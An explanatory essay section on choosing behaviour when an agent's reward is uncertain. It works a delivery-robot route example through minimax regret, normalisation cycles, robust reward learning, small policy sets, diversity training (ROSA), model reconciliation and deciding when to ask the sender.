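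With the three weights, B has the smallest maximum regret on all four scales. The set of available routes can matter more than the scale. If B is closed and the designer divides each candidate's regrets by its range and averages them, A beats C because two of the three candidates rank it higher. Adding a fourth route that takes 600 seconds and passes nobody makes C beat A, even though all three candidates rank the new route last, because it widens their ranges. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that a method can rule out such effects only if it lets one candidate dictate the choice or sometimes picks an option that every candidate ranks below another.

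Rescaling for each delivery can give the robot circular preferences. When only two routes are open, rescaling gives every candidate the same range, so averaging them amounts to a majority vote. If the candidates are a weight of 5, a weight of 40 and a flat penalty of 300 for disturbing anyone, the robot prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The normalisation article proves that every method of this kind can produce such cycles, and recommends setting the scale once, across all the decisions the agent might face. Over the ten example deliveries, the average range is 71 seconds for w = 5, 64 for w = 20 and 113 for w = 100. Dividing by these averages gives largest regrets of 1.86 for A, 0.35 for B and 1.06 for C, so A and C no longer tie.

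### A guarantee against the worst candidate

Lazzati and Metelli start from the feasible set, which contains every reward consistent with the feedback so far. Each piece of feedback f allows a set of rewards $\mathcal{R}_f$, and the feasible set $\mathcal{R}$ is their overlap. The designer then has to output something, x, for a particular purpose. If r is the true reward, the loss is L(r, x). Their robust choice has the smallest worst-case loss:

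$$x^* = \arg\min_x \max_{r\in\mathcal{R}} L(r,x), \qquad \mathcal{I} = \max_{r\in\mathcal{R}} L(r,x^*)$$

The number $\mathcal{I}$ is the loss the designer can't rule out with the current feedback. If x is a policy and L is its regret, this becomes the largest-regret rule, which picks route B and gives an $\mathcal{I}$ of 40 seconds. If x is a reward, the best choice may lie outside the feasible set. For example, suppose only weights of 5 and 100 remain and the loss is the distance between weights. The robust choice is then 52.5, and the robot takes route B, which isn't the best route under either remaining weight.

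Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles a narrower task, estimating how much better one policy is than another:

1. Estimate from recorded runs how often each policy takes each action in each state.
2. Search the feasible set for the rewards that make the difference in return as small and as large as possible. Call these differences m and M.
3. Report the midpoint, (M + m)/2, with a worst-case error of (M − m)/2.

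The second step is tractable because return is linear in the reward, and the kinds of feedback Rob-ReL accepts produce a convex set. The search alternates between moving the reward toward a more extreme difference and raising the penalty for contradicting the feedback.

For the robot, route B beats route A by 2w − 30. If the weight can be anything from 5 to 100, the difference lies between −20 and 170, and the method's estimate is 75 ± 95. A designer who picked an arbitrary weight from the same range could be wrong by as much as 190. If the sender then says that B is better than A, the weight must be at least 15 and the estimate becomes 85 ± 85. The answer settles which route is better, but it reduces the uncertainty about the size of the difference only from ±95 to ±85.

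Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with high probability, the error is at most $\mathcal{I} + \varepsilon$, where ε is a margin the designer chooses. In their bound, making ε ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many recorded runs, and the number of runs also grows with the fifth power of a run's length. The proof assumes that the feedback is true and that at least one reward satisfies all of it with room to spare.

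A simulated road with three lanes and three kinds of item illustrates the method. Alice values the items at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and the algorithm must estimate how much better it is for her to keep moving right than to keep moving left. The true difference is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the possible differences ran from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm returned the midpoint, 0.20 ± 0.82. An arbitrary reward from the feasible set could have been off by as much as 1.64. The estimate was fairly close, but the interval includes zero, so the feedback hadn't established which policy Alice would prefer. The algorithm also received the exact policies and transition probabilities, so the example did not test the step that estimates them.

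### Preparing more than one behaviour

The sender may be unable to state a weight but quite able to press a button marked "fast" or "quiet" before each trip. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, study this kind of arrangement. The designer prepares k policies, and someone picks the most suitable one after learning which candidate is right. The aim is to minimise the largest regret that remains:

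$$\min_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k}\; \max_{M}\; \min_{i}\; \big(V^*(M)-V(M,\pi_i)\big)$$

Here M is a candidate, $V^*(M)$ is the best return possible under it, and $V(M,\pi_i)$ is the return of policy i.

With one route, the robot should prepare B, which has a largest regret of 40 seconds. With two, it should drop B and prepare A and C, which cuts the largest regret to the 10 seconds that A loses under w = 20. Lutz and colleagues likewise found that the second policy always gave the largest drop in regret, and in two of their six kinds of task it removed regret entirely. They also prove that the problem is NP-hard even for one policy, so the calculation can be slow.

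A designer might train one agent per candidate and keep the one with the lowest worst-case regret across the candidates. This can miss a compromise policy that is not the best under any single candidate. In a cliff-walking task with uncertain wind, the agent chosen this way had a worst-case regret of 1.22, compared with 0.66 for the best policy overall. In three maintenance tasks with uncertain costs, this method did as well as the full search. Those tasks are closer to the problem of uncertain rewards.

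If nobody can press a button, the robot could choose its route at random. Taking B on 79% of trips and C on 21% lowers the largest average regret from 40 seconds to 32. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives an example with two actions in which the policy with the best worst case takes each action half the time. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) similarly shows that when the data don't reveal whether a treatment helps or harms, minimising the largest regret means choosing at random who gets treated.

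The scale problem affects mixtures too. If the designer divides regrets by their range, the best mixture is 93% B and 7% A, so the robot leans toward the faster route instead of the quieter one. A mixture also protects people only on average. Under the first mixture, a sender in a hurry still waits 150 seconds for about one parcel in five.

### Variety as a response to uncertain rewards

GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that varied behaviour is the rational response when the reward is uncertain. The usual way to get variety is to add a bonus for acting unpredictably, but this also leads an agent to take actions that are bad under every candidate. Their method, ROSA (Randomized Objectives, Set Actions), has the policy make n independent attempts and scores the best attempt under each possible reward:

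$$\mathbb{E}_{Y_1,\dots,Y_n\sim\pi}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\rho}\big[\max_{i} R(Y_i)\big]\Big]$$

Here $Y_1,\dots,Y_n$ are the attempts and ρ gives the probability of each reward. During training, an attempt gets credit only for raising the best score in its group, so repeating an answer that already scores well gets no credit.

Suppose there are m equally likely rewards, and each pays 1 for a different answer and 0 for everything else. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the best policy gives each of the m answers equally often, for any n of at least 2. They also cover rewards with unequal probabilities $\alpha_1, \alpha_2, \dots$. Let $s_i = \alpha_i^{-1/(n-1)}$, which is larger for less probable rewards. The share of attempts that should go to answer i is then

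$$p_i = 1-(k-1)\,\frac{s_i}{s_1+\dots+s_k}$$

where k is the number of answers the policy uses, starting with the most probable. If the three delivery weights have probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, and each pays only for its own best route, the mixture depends heavily on n:

| Attempts (n) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 41% | 41% | 17% |
| 8 | 36% | 36% | 29% |

The number of attempts should therefore match the number of options that somebody will compare, because variety helps the sender only if someone can choose among the results. A sender who sees all three routes on a screen and picks one gets an average return of −112 across the three equally likely weights, compared with −132 for always taking B. But the robot carries each parcel only once, and if it picks a route at random with equal chances, the average falls to −156.

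The experiments with language models fit this pattern. In one, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 2 2B, on mathematics problems with four rewards, each rewarding correct answers within a different range of lengths. Ordinary training produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters. ROSA produced answers in all four ranges and was as likely as ordinary training to include a correct one among several attempts. That could suit users who differ in how much explanation they want, but the rewards differed only in length, and a published example of a long answer mostly repeats itself. It goes through the same short calculation four times and adds general remarks about complex numbers.

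Another experiment used eight judges per problem, each of which accepted one particular answer. Only six, three or one of them accepted the right answer, and the model wasn't told which. ROSA handled the wrong judges better than ordinary training and two cautious ways of combining the scores: taking their minimum, or subtracting their standard deviation from their mean. On AIME 2025, competition problems not used in training, models trained with ROSA were more likely to include a correct answer among several attempts.

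The cautious methods were unlikely to do well in this test. With even one wrong judge, the minimum score for the right answer is 0, the same as for any other answer. With three right judges out of eight, the mean minus the standard deviation is −0.11 for the right answer and 0 for an answer that every judge rejects. So the comparison shows that these methods fail when most judges are wrong in this way, but it is weaker evidence about reward models that are usually right and share a few errors.

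Suppose each of the eight judges accepts a different answer, and the policy gives each answer equally often. Any single answer is right 12.5% of the time, but eight attempts include the right one 66% of the time. The variety helps someone who can check the mathematics, but someone who reads only the first answer will usually get a wrong one.

### Making the candidates agree

Another approach is to change the candidates until they agree. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) gives a procedure for this, which Behzad and colleagues tested on prediction models. Where two models disagree, it uses recorded outcomes to correct whichever is wrong. Each correction lowers that model's error, so the process has to end. As Behzad and colleagues state the theorem, after at most 3,200 corrections, two models that began with squared errors of 0.2 will differ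 by more than 0.2 on fewer than 5% of cases.

Roth and colleagues stress that the procedure guarantees agreement, not truth. They compare a world where every day has a 50% chance of rain with one where God chose the rainy days at random before time began. Weather records can't distinguish the two. Similarly, a sender who accepts route B on half of mornings may be undecided, or may object whenever there is an unrecorded meeting.

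Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, extend the idea to 25 models at once. Their pairwise method finds the two models that disagree most and identifies the one with the larger error where they disagree. It shifts that model's predictions by

$$z = \lambda\,(\bar y-\bar f) + (1-\lambda)\,(\bar c-\bar f)$$

Here $\bar f$ is the faulty model's average prediction for those cases, $\bar y$ is the actual rate, and $\bar c$ is the average prediction of all 25 models. The weight λ sets how much the outcomes count compared with the consensus. The method keeps the shift only if it reduces the error on recorded outcomes. Across four data sets, the rate of disagreement fell by 91% to nearly 100%, while accuracy changed by −0.7% to +2.6% relative to averaging the models.

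Rewards have no recorded $\bar y$. If a designer sets λ to zero and drops the check against outcomes, the three robots' weights move toward their average of 41.7. Every robot then takes route B, so the robots no longer disagree, even though nobody has learned anything about the sender.

Two other methods from the same study depend on recorded outcomes. Local patching corrects a model that errs in one direction on similar cases, which can catch errors that all the models share. Pairwise reconciliation alone leaves many such errors in place because it examines only disagreements. Outlier correction changes a recorded outcome when the models' average prediction strongly contradicts it. This would be risky for rewards. If a sender prefers both A and C to B, which no weight per person can explain, changing that answer would erase the best evidence that the right reward is missing from the candidates.

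The sender's judgement of real trips is the nearest thing to an outcome. Suppose the w = 20 and w = 100 candidates disagree about B and C on crowded mornings. The designer could show the sender both trips on 20 such mornings, without using the answers to train either candidate. With the earlier noise model and β = 0.1, the w = 20 candidate predicts that the sender will choose B 98% of the time, and the w = 100 candidate predicts 2%. If the sender chooses B on 14 of the 20 mornings, both predictions are wrong, and a weight of about 52 would fit better.

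Complaints are easier to collect but biased. People along route A may complain about the robot, while nobody in the corridor knows that a parcel on route C came late. The robot also gets reactions only to the route it took. A designer who treats silence as approval may correct the wrong candidate, so it helps to ask about a few uneventful trips too.

### Deferring to a person

Some disagreement will remain even after such corrections. Roth and colleagues discuss Kasey, one of the 1% of people about whom two reconciled models still disagree. Because such cases are rare, they suggest giving them to a panel of experts, or giving Kasey the benefit of the doubt. The second option works only when it is clear which result the person wants, and in the robot's case it is not.

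The three robots disagree on four of the ten example deliveries, and asking about all four would be a nuisance. The designer can instead have the robot ask only when even the best available route has a large possible regret. When A and B are open, B's largest regret is 20 seconds. On the other two deliveries, the best route's largest regret is 40 seconds. If an interruption delays the sender by 30 seconds, the robot should take B without asking in the first situation and consider asking in the second. This rule is cautious because it uses the largest regret, and an answer will usually save less time than that.

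Waiting for a reply also delays the robot. If the sender is away from their desk for ten minutes, a robot that stays in the post room loses 600 seconds, while even the worst choice of route loses only 210. An answer can save at most 40 seconds, so the robot should leave by route B if none has arrived within 40 seconds.
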